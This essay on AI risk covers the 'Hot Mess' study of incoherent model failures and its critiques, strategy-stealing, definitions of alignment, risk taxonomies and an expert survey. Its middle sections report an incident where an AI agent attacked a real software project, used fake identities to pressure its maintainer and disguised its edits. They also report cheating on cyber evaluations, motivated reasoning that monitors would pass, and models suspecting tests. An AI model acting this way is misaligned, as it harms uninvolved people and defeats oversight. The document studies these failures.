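People use many things they don't understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone explained, in 1971, how it relieves pain. They relied on experience and trials, and many AI products may need nothing more. But trials work well for drugs because a drug acts in much the same way on later patients, and doctors can withdraw it if it harms them. An AI system can recognise that it is being tested, and its developers may soon give it far more power than it had during the test. People can tolerate not understanding a system while its mistakes are small and reversible, so the case for understanding is strongest for systems that could do permanent damage.

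Understanding a system also does not give it good aims. If researchers found that an agent prioritized short lists over healthy patients, they would still need a way to change it, and someone would have to decide what its aims should be. Understanding does little to reassure people who see power as the hazard, because a repressive government could understand its AI systems perfectly well.

The most awkward objection is that understanding can speed up capability. A theory that explains how training makes deception more common could also help developers make profitable skills more common. A proof checker can supply unlimited feedback for training better mathematicians and programmers, and an AI system that finds hundreds of bugs for defenders can find them for attackers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that capability doubles every year and understanding every two years. If they start level,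 capability will be eight times as far along as understanding after six years. Now suppose research makes understanding double every 18 months but also makes capability double every nine. After six years, people will understand twice as much as they would have without the research, but capability will be 16 times as far along as understanding.

Understanding AI better can also help people build stronger AI, which is a reason to choose carefully which kinds of understanding to pursue. Auditing a model for hidden goals, or proving that it cannot delete records, probably helps people control AI more than it helps them build stronger AI. A general theory of training could easily help more with building stronger AI, unless limits on the pace of development keep companies from using it to move faster.

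## Do AI systems fail by pursuing a wrong goal consistently?

Which remedies to fund first depends partly on the way capable AI systems fail. Suppose a hospital finds that its AI booking agent mishandled 200 patients last year. If nearly all had complicated illnesses, the agent was probably pursuing a goal the hospital did not want, so the hospital should correct that goal or limit how hard the agent optimises. If the patients have nothing in common, the failures look more like industrial accidents. The hospital then needs the reliability engineering that keeps aircraft and power stations safe, such as independent checks, backup systems and ways to undo a mistake.

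The account based on strong optimisation depends on AI systems failing consistently, because its theorems about proxies apply to systems that keep pushing towards one outcome. The accounts based on power or human agency depend on this less, since people can misuse an erratic system or come to rely on one.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which kind of failure is more common. They gave a model the same task many times and split its average error into two parts:

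error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how much the answers scatter around their average. Statisticians usually apply this formula to many retrained copies of a model, but Hägele and colleagues kept the model fixed. Only the randomness in generating each answer changed between attempts and, on some tests, the worked examples in the prompt. Their measure of incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

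incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and a score of 1 means its mistakes follow no pattern.

Two systems can have the same error and very different incoherence. Suppose two booking agents each have to send four patients to the right one of four clinics, and the hospital repeats the exercise many times. The steady agent always gets three patients right and always sends the fourth to the same wrong clinic. The erratic agent gets each patient right 75% of the time and otherwise picks one of the three wrong clinics at random. To score a choice, write 1 for the chosen clinic and 0 for the others, do the same for the correct clinic, and add up the squared differences. A right choice scores 0 and a wrong one scores 2. Added up over the four patients, the averages are:

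| Agent | Patients sent to the wrong clinic | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 25% | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Erratic | 25% | 2 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 83% |

The hospital could largely fix the erratic agent by running it nine times for each patient and taking the most common answer, which would be right more than 95% of the time. Doing the same with the steady agent would change nothing. Hägele and colleagues used a different formula, based on KL distance, for their main results, but this one gave similar results.

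### Longer reasoning and larger models

The experiments used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, with about 30 attempts at each task. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairing real software, and answering questions about how a model would behave in safety-related situations, such as whether it would accept changes to its goals.

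In every setting, the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts that were longer than usual were about as accurate as shorter ones, but considerably more incoherent. Giving the models a larger reasoning budget, however, made most of them slightly less incoherent.

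Averaging several answers also reduced variance in proportion to the number averaged, as the theory predicts, while bias stayed the same. Averaging ten of the erratic booking agent's answers, for example, would cut its variance from 1.67 to 0.17 and its incoherence from 83% to 33%. But Hägele and colleagues note that this is impractical for an agent acting in the world, which usually cannot undo an action and try again.

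Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on questions of every difficulty. As model size increased, the remaining errors became less incoherent on easy questions, but incoherence stayed the same or rose on the hardest ones. The trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues used a synthetic experiment to test whether a model learns the right objective faster than it learns to pursue an objective well. They wrote a simple program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a surface shaped like a long, narrow bowl, then trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million adjustable numbers, to imitate it. Each network then took 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger networks ended closer to the bottom, but as network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error. The researchers infer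 that the networks learned where to go before they learned to keep going there reliably.

The experiment could hardly have shown the networks pursuing a wrong goal, though, because every example they imitated headed for the right one. A test of whether systems acquire wrong goals needs training data that fit more than one goal, as in the platform game, where the coin was always at the right-hand end.

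Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but is less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. They say their results make research on reward hacking and misspecification relatively more important, although accidents might seem to call for reliability engineering. They divide bias into two gaps, one between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and one between that objective and what the designers intended. This is close to the split between inner and outer alignment. They think the second gap was negligible in their tasks, which had clear right answers. Where the objective is poor, they worry that the second gap will come to dominate, because better models reduce variance and the first gap but cannot correct a mistake in the objective. The study is therefore an argument against giving priority to goals that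 nobody trained for, but it does not weaken the case for better objectives.

### What a share of the error leaves out

RobertM argues in the post *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that the share of error due to variance is a poor guide to danger. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost perfectly incoherent by this measure, but RobertM thinks it might still coherently pursue goals contrary to human interests. One of the paper's researchers replied that such a model would be much safer, because any wrong goal it pursued would probably differ between copies and from one moment to the next.

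That answer depends on how many tasks people give the model and how much harm each failure does. Suppose an older model does 1,000 tasks a year and fails at 20% of them, and half of those failures are systematic. It fails systematically 100 times. A newer model fails at 2% of its tasks, and a tenth of those failures are systematic, but companies give it a million tasks a year because it is much better. It fails systematically 2,000 times. Incoherence, the share of failures that aren't systematic, has risen from 50% to 90%, yet there are 20 times as many systematic failures. Each one may also do more harm, because people trust better models with more important work, and because errors in the same direction add up instead of partly cancelling out as scattered ones do.

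A model can also show bias on a benchmark without having a goal, for example by always picking the same wrong answer to a chemistry question. RobertM distinguishes bias caused by a lack of ability, as with the smaller networks in the synthetic experiment, from bias caused by a tendency to aim at something else. The formula doesn't separate the two. It can also miss a deceptive system. The researcher replied that a schemer would show up as bias because it consistently achieves an outcome its developers did not want. This is true once the schemer acts on its goal, but a system that behaved well in tests and waited would add nothing to the bias those tests measure.

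*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the result on reasoning length. For many questions, a short argument can plausibly support only one or two of the answers, while a long argument can support several. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, whatever the model. The critique accepts that length and incoherence are correlated but doubts that this reveals anything about the models. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. If so, knowing that failures are erratic would not be enough to choose a remedy.

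The researchers accepted some of the criticism. One wrote that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and that they had measured how consistent errors were across separate attempts. They had not studied whether the errors within a single attempt are related. They revised their blog post about the paper, where they had imagined an AI system that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry. But they defended the main inference, arguing that measured trends in small systems have often predicted trends in large ones, and are a better guide to superintelligence than thought experiments.

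They also disagreed with RobertM about model size. RobertM reads most of the experiments as showing that incoherence stays level or falls as models grow. They replied that incoherence clearly rises with intelligence in two of three settings. Those two are the synthetic experiment and an earlier survey, in which one small group of people ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence and another group ranked them by coherence. The third setting, the only one that measures actual language models, gave mixed results. The finding about length is therefore much better supported than the finding about size. The study dates from the summer of 2025, and companies now use models that work for far longer without help.

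### An agent that kept trying

In July 2026, UK AISI ran a security exercise in which AI agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. To test the limits of what the models could do, it gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations unconnected to the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions that AISI counted, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

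In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered adopting a new identity. One agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. The maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm.

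Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. According to AISI, it did so to finish its task, which is close to the opposite of getting distracted by French poetry. The agent was pursuing the goal AISI had set, but it had too little regard for limits that AISI had assumed it would respect without being told. The failure therefore resembles the persistent pursuit of a misspecified objective. It does not show that the model had acquired a secret goal of its own.

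The conditions of the exercise explain some of the agent's behavior. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the exercise appear unsolvable unless the agent exceeded its limits, but in others the agent misbehaved even though it had everything it needed. The programmer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no cyber filters attacked real targets. AISI cautions that it saw few such events and cannot say how likely they are elsewhere.

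Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests, after someone mistakenly connected a supposedly closed simulation to the internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. Milder misconduct is far more common. In the same month as the incident, UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

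The incident also exposes a limit of the incoherence measure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. If an agent misbehaves with probability p in repeated attempts at a task, and the right amount of misbehaviour is zero, the squared-error formula gives:

error = p  
bias² = p²  
variance = p(1 − p)  
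incoherence = 1 − p

If the 43 runs count as repeats of one task, p is 21%, so incoherence is 79%. The measure would class the failure as mostly erratic, although in the worst run the agent pursued one goal through a long series of steps. Any misconduct that occurs in a minority of attempts scores high on incoherence, however purposeful it is within a run. For a person affected by the misconduct, consistency within the run matters more than consistency across runs.

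### What the replays showed

AISI then investigated whether Mythos 5 had honestly mistaken the people it was targeting for simulated characters in the exercise, as it had described them during the incident. If so, better information should have stopped the model.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode in a simulation with no internet connection. An agent on a long task works partly from a summary of its progress. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and added text that suggested or stated outright that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. They then let the model continue, and separately asked it about the situation.

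After about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But even with 16 additions, it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

Five of the six other models in this comparison also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that an attack would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap between their answers and their conduct. The models explicitly considered the possibility of harm in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model.

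Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' reasoning, and all of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the attack to go ahead. For instance, Mythos 5 often concluded that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though plenty of human programmers keep such a file. Random confusion should have produced some bad arguments for the opposite conclusion too. The researchers may have missed some of these, because the opposite conclusion was true and people are less likely to notice a bad argument for something they know to be right. Still, the pattern looks much more like motivated reasoning than random confusion.

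But the replays also revealed an inconsistency between what the model said and what it did. Yudkowsky (2026), in *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)*, had already suggested, from using other models, that the part of an AI system that talks to people does not seem to control the part that does the work. He compares the talking part to the German ambassador in Moscow in 1941, who worked sincerely for good relations and learned of the invasion only hours before it began. On this view, a system can pursue a task very consistently without having a single consistent set of values. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest a more ordinary cause, that alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions.

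Newer models did better. Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack in any of the replays, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected it was in an alignment test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of being tested explains the progress.

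Motivated reasoning weakens monitoring, a standard tool of reliability engineering. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can easily catch an agent that is confused, but an agent that justifies each step gives the monitor reasons to approve. Anthropic concluded that its monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour. Restricting what an agent can access works against both kinds of failure because it doesn't depend on why the agent misbehaves. AISI has since tightened its controls on internet access and is introducing monitoring that can block actions as they happen.

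### Are today's models single-minded maximisers?

Early theorists of AI risk expected a more extreme kind of consistency. They argued that a system at any level of intelligence could have almost any goal, and that most goals would give it reason to gain resources, avoid shutdown and deceive opponents. In Bostrom's example, an AI system told to make exactly a million paperclips can never be completely certain it has counted correctly, so it turns the solar system into equipment for checking the count.

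AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) argues that language models don't fit this picture, because they learned mostly by imitating human writing and so have roughly human goals in conversation, and because their reasoning has improved enormously without turning them into maximisers. The essay also cites the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who found logical gaps in the argument that AI systems would by default use harmful means to their ends. Peter Salib, who co-wrote the essay, has argued that an AI system might decline to build a more powerful successor for the same reason people should hesitate to build one, which is that the builder could not be sure the successor would share its goals. Arepo's *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* (2026) goes further, arguing that the idea of universally useful subgoals is too vague to have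 predicted much and that its clear predictions were poor.

The conduct of Mythos 5 fits this criticism fairly well. It was trying to finish one limited exercise, and an ambitious human intruder might have used the same tricks, so imitation could explain them. But the early theory was also partly right, since the agent created fake accounts on its own because they were useful for its task, even though its goal was limited. A system that pursues a series of modest goals too hard could do serious damage without resembling the paperclip maker.

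AI Frontiers also explains why the comparison may become less reassuring. After reasoning models learn to imitate, developers train them in a second phase by rewarding correct answers, whatever reasoning produced them. AlphaZero, which taught itself chess, learned in a similar way and developed strategies no human had shown it. The more of a model's ability comes from this second phase, the less its human-like beginnings may shape its goals.

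Training for long tasks also pushes AI systems to become less erratic. If an agent has a 1% chance of losing track at each step of a 500-step job, it will finish about one attempt in 150. To finish half of them, it has to cut that chance to 0.14%. RobertM points out that AI companies are working hard to build systems that can solve very difficult problems over long periods. One of the researchers replied that the companies are trying to reduce errors overall, not to change the balance between bias and variance. That describes the companies' intentions correctly, but the paper also notes that variance usually accumulates over a long task unless something corrects it. An agent has to become less erratic to get good at long tasks, but it can succeed by its developers' measure while having a misspecified objective. Progress on long tasks should therefore remove erratic failures faster than systematic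 failures caused by a misspecified objective. This argument rests on what training rewards, though, and nobody has yet measured the effect over tasks that last for days.

An AI system can be dangerous without becoming especially coherent. One commenter on RobertM's post says Google is probably less coherent than it was with ten employees, because its parts now work toward different goals, but it is far more capable. Powerful AI might likewise waste much of its effort and still overwhelm people who try to stop it.

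### A test with repeated long tasks

Researchers could make progress on this question by giving an agent the same long task a hundred times and recording how each failed attempt ended. They should compare final outcomes rather than individual steps, because a persistent agent may take a different route each time. Suppose 20 attempts fail. If the failures are spread evenly over ten outcomes, two failures picked at random will match about 5% of the time. If 18 of the 20 end the same way, for instance with the agent having access that nobody gave it, two failures picked at random will match about 81% of the time.

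Matching outcomes would not be enough to prove a goal, since a broken tool could stop every attempt at the same point. The researchers would also have to change the obstacles. A failure caused by a broken tool should disappear once the tool works, while a goal-directed system should find another way to the same outcome. AISI ran a small version of this test when it replayed an episode after changing what Mythos 5 knew, and the model continued the attack anyway. However, the replays covered only that episode and began when the model was already about to act.

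The trend in how often failures match would matter more than any single result. If they match more often as tasks get longer and models improve, remedies for goals and optimisation should come first. Developers should improve the objective if the matching failures score well on their own measure, and look more closely at what the system learned if nobody rewarded those failures. If failures match less often, or stop matching once someone repairs the tools, the case for reliability engineering becomes much stronger.

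The most capable models may be hard to test this way because they may recognise the test. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replays because it suspected a simulation too often for the results to be informative. The most convincing data may therefore have to come from records of real work. Companies have many repeated tasks, but they seldom publish how the failures ended.

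## Would AI systems with the right goals be enough?

Suppose developers learn to give AI systems exactly the goals they intend, and the systems keep those goals however capable they become. That would remove most of the catastrophic risk if the danger lies in strong optimisation of a wrong goal, but much of the risk would remain on the other accounts. An obedient booking agent would still remove patients from the waiting list if the minister wanted it to, and the hospital's staff could still forget how to run the list. Whether alignment would be enough depends on how much aligned AI could help with those other problems, and on what people count as solving alignment.

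### Aligned AI as an ally

An aligned system can help people with other problems as well as avoid causing harm itself. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (Carlsmith, 2025) calls the most important kind of help "transition benefits". Aligned AI could make the next generation of systems safe, or warn people that it can't. It could help people deal with dangerous systems from less careful developers, help governments reach agreements, and advise on the ethical questions that advanced AI raises. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), would also use AI to repair flaws in critical infrastructure before attackers can exploit them. Aligned AI could help individuals too. A patient's own agent could argue with the hospital's agent on her behalf, and a good AI adviser could remind her that she once wanted to walk in the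 mountains.

Shah and colleagues expect AI systems to take over much of safety research, with each aligned generation helping to align the next. They point out that this requires alignment, because monitoring and access limits may stop a misaligned system from doing severe harm but cannot make it try its best at research that people may be unable to check.

AI systems with the right goals are enough only if they can keep up with any AI that acts against people. As Christiano (2019) states in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, this requires that for any strategy an unaligned AI might use to gain influence over the distant future, a group of people with about the same resources can use a similar one to gain about as much. Their influence must also be flexible, so that they can decide later what to do with it.

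The strategy-stealing assumption takes its name from a proof about games like noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts. The second player cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy too. Christiano introduced the assumption to support a similar argument by Jessica Taylor. Suppose unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources, and people with aligned AI control the other 99%. People could form 99 groups, each with the same resources as the unaligned AI and using the same strategy. By symmetry, each group should expect to gain as much influence as the unaligned AI, which leaves people with about 99% of the total.

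Under this argument, people would keep only the share of resources they start with. If unaligned AI already controlled 90% of resources when people learned to align their own systems, copying its strategy would leave people with about 10%.

### Where copying fails

Christiano listed many ways the assumption could be false. The most obvious is that people have not solved alignment. An unaligned AI can then use abilities that nobody can put to work for people, so they cannot copy strategies that depend on those abilities. Other items on his list would remain after a technical solution:

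- People's values may drift, or AI may manipulate them, so that the influence people keep no longer serves what they wanted.
- People need food, air and a tolerable climate. An AI that needs none of these can make threats that people cannot make in return.
- An AI may be more willing than people are to risk destroying a great deal.
- Many people care more about the next few years than about the distant future, so they will spend resources that an unaligned AI would use to gain lasting influence.

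Of these disadvantages, the lasting ones matter much more than the one-time ones. If people devote only a tenth of their 99% to the long term, the AI's 1% becomes about 9% of the resources competing for long-term influence. Christiano regards this as a one-time loss that does not change the basic contest. But if caution limits the growth of people's resources to 5% a year while the AI's grow by 10%, the AI catches up in about 99 years, even if it starts with only 1%.

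Wei Dai replied that even a one-time loss could deprive people of much of the future's potential value, if careful reflection would have led them to care more about the long term. His main objection was that an AI system's obedience may conflict with its ability to compete. An obedient system defers to its user's mistakes, which an unaligned AI can exploit. For example, a user who does not understand a subtle strategy will not let the system copy it.

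Christiano answered that he imagined the user saying something more like "make me money, and then make sure I stay in control of it", rather than ordering the system to start a car company. Dai pointed out that Christiano's earlier descriptions of safe systems had involved much narrower wishes, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. He suspected that Christiano was using narrow wishes to argue that a system was safe and broad ones to argue that it could compete. Christiano replied that the narrow examples described one step in training, and that the finished system would serve the preferences its user would have on reflection.

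That reply removes the inconsistency, but it makes the strategy depend on AI systems predicting people's reflective preferences, which is difficult if those preferences are unsettled. Christiano also acknowledged that even if somebody knows how to align AI, many other people may not bother to, and may hand their resources to an unaligned system because it seems like a good idea at the time. He thought this failure belonged on his list.

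### Whose wishes aligned AI would serve

If the strategy-stealing assumption is true, each group's influence over the future stays roughly proportional to the resources it starts with. A company with a thousand times as much computing power as a town could expect to keep a thousand times as much influence, however well aligned the town's AI systems are. This is uncomfortable for people who worry about power, because aligned AI would protect people from unaligned AI but leave them about as unequal as before.

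In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) consider an AI system aligned with some group of people. Its goal gives no weight to anyone outside the group, so a sufficiently powerful system could help the group dominate everyone else. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that alignment does not involve this danger by definition, because the group could include everyone whose interests matter morally.

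But companies have little reason to build a system like that. Customers pay for an assistant that does their own tasks well, so companies gain by aligning AI to its users, even if that somewhat weakens protection against misuse. This fits Nielsen's argument that markets will supply alignment and neglect other kinds of safety. Companies and governments also have reason to favour themselves. Even people in the original group would have limited protection, because anyone who can retrain the system can align it with somebody else.

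Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also distinguish static from dynamic alignment. A statically aligned system has goals that match people's goals today, so it can become misaligned when people change their minds. A dynamically aligned system keeps following people's goals as they change. This protects better against an AI takeover, but it can also make a human takeover easier, because such a system is more useful to a would-be dictator, whose plans may take years and need constant revision.

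### Harm that no single system causes

The objection so far is that aligned AI may serve the wrong people. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, argues that aligned AI could also do serious harm while serving everyone as intended, because people and AI systems affect each other in ways nobody planned. He writes that alignment "does not compose", meaning that systems that are each aligned may not be aligned as a group.

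Suppose ten hospitals share a pool of 100 agency nurses, and each has an AI agent that does exactly what its own hospital wants. At the standard rate of pay, each hospital gets ten nurses. An agent can attract more by offering 20% extra, so they all do, and each hospital still gets ten nurses but pays 20% more for them. No agent misunderstood or disobeyed its hospital. The agents could agree to stop bidding, which would make them aligned as a group, but they would then in effect be a cartel, and the nurses would lose the pay rise. Großmann expects this pattern at every level. Aligning a group of systems doesn't settle what happens when the group deals with other people and institutions.

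A single system can also change the conditions it works in. Großmann cites research on software that predicts where crime will occur. Police observe more crime where the software sends them, and the software uses those observations to send still more police there. This cycle can escalate even when the police record crime accurately wherever they are. In another of his examples, an AI assistant helps a small group of hackers with an unfamiliar computer system they would otherwise have given up on. The assistant explains how the system is built, interprets its logs and helps adapt some code. Each answer is permissible on its own, but together they make the attack possible.

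The evidence about groups of AI agents is suggestive. In one study that Großmann describes, organisations of several agents achieved business goals better than single agents but scored worse on ethical criteria, even though their models were trained to follow Claude's constitution. He acknowledges that none of the studies he cites established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with, so the results could come from flaws in the agents as well as from their interaction. The case of the nurses does not depend on this evidence, because it follows from ordinary competition.

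It is less clear that these harms would be catastrophic. Großmann replies that nobody can identify catastrophic risks in advance in a complex society, where small changes interact and cross thresholds. That is a reason to keep watching, but it does not show that the remaining risk is large. Defenders of alignment can also argue that aligned AI would help people notice such harms and agree on a response. This seems likely to work when most of the people involved want the harm to stop. For instance, if AI-written letters overwhelm an office that handles public comments, officials and developers both have reason to fix the problem. It is less likely to work when each participant gains by continuing, as in gradual disempowerment.

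Großmann recommends measures that can be taken before alignment is solved. During training, developers would assess a system's likely effects on society, and afterwards they would monitor its actual effects. Researchers would simulate how groups of agents compete and cooperate. Whoever deploys an agent would remain identifiable and accountable for what it does.

### What counts as solving alignment

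Großmann also warns against inferring from a bad outcome that a system was misaligned. Suppose an AI system had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. Judged by the intentions and knowledge of the time, it would have done well. If transformers later caused severe harm, judging the system by results would make it misaligned in retrospect. Alignment would then be enough to prevent disaster by definition, because any system that contributed to one would count as misaligned. The question of whether alignment is enough is only worth asking if people define alignment without reference to outcomes.

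Carlsmith offers a definition that meets this condition. He starts from two goals. One is to avoid a loss of control, in which AI systems seek power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended, and end up as the dominant actors on the planet. The other is access to the main benefits of superintelligence, such as cures for diseases. He then separates three ways of avoiding a loss of control:

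| Outcome | Do people build superintelligent agents? | Can people safely use the agents' main abilities? |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding the problem | No | There are no such agents to use |
| Handling the problem | Yes | No, perhaps only for limited tasks or in strict confinement |
| Solving the problem | Yes | Yes, and people have access to the main benefits |

People can therefore reach safety without solving alignment. They might get most of the benefits that way, for example from narrow tools or from many fast systems only slightly more capable than people. Carlsmith uses the term "costly non-failure" for cases where avoiding or handling the problem means giving up the main benefits. He would accept that outcome if necessary, but it may not last, because somebody else may build the agents later.

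Carlsmith says that solving alignment, as he defines it, is not enough on its own. His definition leaves open what the AI systems want, so a superintelligence with imperfect goals would qualify if people could safely get its best work from it. It also leaves open what people do with that work. The problem would still count as solved if a totalitarian government had access to the benefits and used them for repression. If a doomsday cult built an AI system to destroy the world, the system would not have gone rogue in his sense, since its designers intended the destruction. One developer might also solve the problem when another's system had already gone rogue.

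He also describes stricter standards. Permanent safety would rule out a loss of control forever. Fully competitive safety would let careful developers keep pace with even the most reckless ones. Complete alignment would require AI systems that share the values people would endorse after unlimited reflection. Complete alignment would come much closer to solving the remaining problems, at least for the people whose values the systems shared. But developers would first have to answer most of the questions about values that alignment was supposed to leave to other people.

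Much of the disagreement therefore comes from using "alignment" to mean both a modest achievement and a very ambitious one. The modest one leaves misuse and conflict to other remedies, while the ambitious one covers more of these problems but nobody can plan on having it soon. Carlsmith does not think complete alignment is necessary, and complains that people expect alignment to "solve the whole future" in advance. He aims to give people safe and capable help in time to use it. That seems the best version of the case for alignment, and its success depends on who gets the help and how much time they have left.

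### A remedy for each kind of risk

Companies and governments cannot wait for researchers to agree on one account, so they usually list the risks and assign a remedy to each. Shah and colleagues group risks according to differences in how people would reduce them, such as whether a person or an AI system has bad intentions:

| Risk area | What happens | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user tells the AI to cause harm, against the developer's intent | Protect the model from theft, restrict access, train it to refuse, and monitor users |
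| Misalignment | The AI knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend | Train it with better oversight, and limit and monitor what it can do in case training fails |
| Mistakes | The AI causes harm without realising it | Improve its abilities, check its actions, release it in stages, and keep it out of extreme situations |
| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or AI systems cause harm together, and fixing any one of them would not have prevented it | New norms and institutions, often different for each risk |

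A list like this lets people start work without agreeing on the main danger. A security team can protect a model from thieves while another team studies its goals, and a manager can see which risks nobody is working on. The list also makes a company's promises easier to check, because an outsider can ask what the company has done about each risk.

Google DeepMind's plan covers only the first two rows. Shah and colleagues leave out mistakes because ordinary safety engineering has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and they expect it to work about as well for AI. They leave out structural risks because a developer is poorly placed to create norms and institutions. Both decisions are reasonable for one company, but if every developer makes them, no one is responsible for the risks that need the most cooperation. These include many of the risks that worry people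 who see the danger as a loss of human agency. Technical work could still help with these risks. For example, if developers could train a model to follow any rule, governments could regulate AI with rules too loosely worded to write as code.

It can also be hard to tell which row a case belongs in. In AISI's replays, for example, Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking a software project even when it acknowledged, in answer to a separate question, that this would harm a real person. Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" in a very broad sense, so they would probably call this misalignment. Someone who uses the word more narrowly might call it a mistake and recommend giving the model better information, but better information did not stop the attacks.

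Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the areas overlap and do not cover everything. In their example, a misaligned system recruits a criminal to help it steal its own weights, the internal numbers that make up the model. They would apply the remedies for both areas and leave remedies designed for the combination to later research. A list works less well for causes that lie in one row and do damage in the others. A race between companies is a structural risk that makes the other three worse, so a company that works only on the first two rows will treat the effects of the race without addressing the race itself.

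### What 272 experts expected

A much longer list gives some idea of which risks experts expect to remain. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

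The survey covered 24 kinds of risk. Peter Slattery, one of the survey's authors, and his colleagues had derived this classification from 1,725 risks in 74 earlier frameworks. For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. They did this once assuming business as usual, and once assuming that organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. The top level, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy.

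Under business as usual, the average chance of catastrophe was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic mitigation it stayed above 10% for five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. It was at least 5% for every risk on the list. These are the figures for the risks closest to the accounts compared here:

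| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic mitigation | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 22% | 12% | 10 points |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 9 points |
| Centralisation of power | 18% | 11% | 7 points |
| Misalignment | 17% | 9% | 8 points |
| Competition between developers or states | 17% | 7% | 10 points |

The averages hardly support the idea that experts think misalignment is fixable and concentrated power is not, although one expert did write that centralisation is "difficult to reverse through technical interventions alone". Misalignment fell by 8 points and centralisation by 7, and they ended just either side of a 10% line that Saeri and colleagues describe as a reference level only. Competition, which is as much an institutional problem as centralisation, fell by more than half.

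Saeri and colleagues say their design also cannot show whether a risk fell a long way because experts think it is easy to reduce, because work on it has already begun, or because it started high and had further to fall. They described the mitigation scenario in a single sentence, so one expert may have imagined a treaty and another better testing. They also did not ask the experts which remedies would work.

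The 9% figure for misalignment is especially hard to interpret because the dangerous capabilities category, at 12%, also includes mass harm by misaligned systems. The figures also cannot be combined into a chance that at least one of the risks would cause a catastrophe. The study did not ask for that chance, and the risks share causes, so it cannot be calculated as if they were independent. For 18 independent risks with a 10% chance each, it would be 85%.

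All these numbers are opinions. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk, and those who agreed to take part may be more worried than their colleagues. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. A loss of $100 billion is far less severe than the permanent disempowerment of humanity. The survey is fair evidence that people who study these risks do not expect moderate efforts to remove any of them, but weak evidence about which to work on first.

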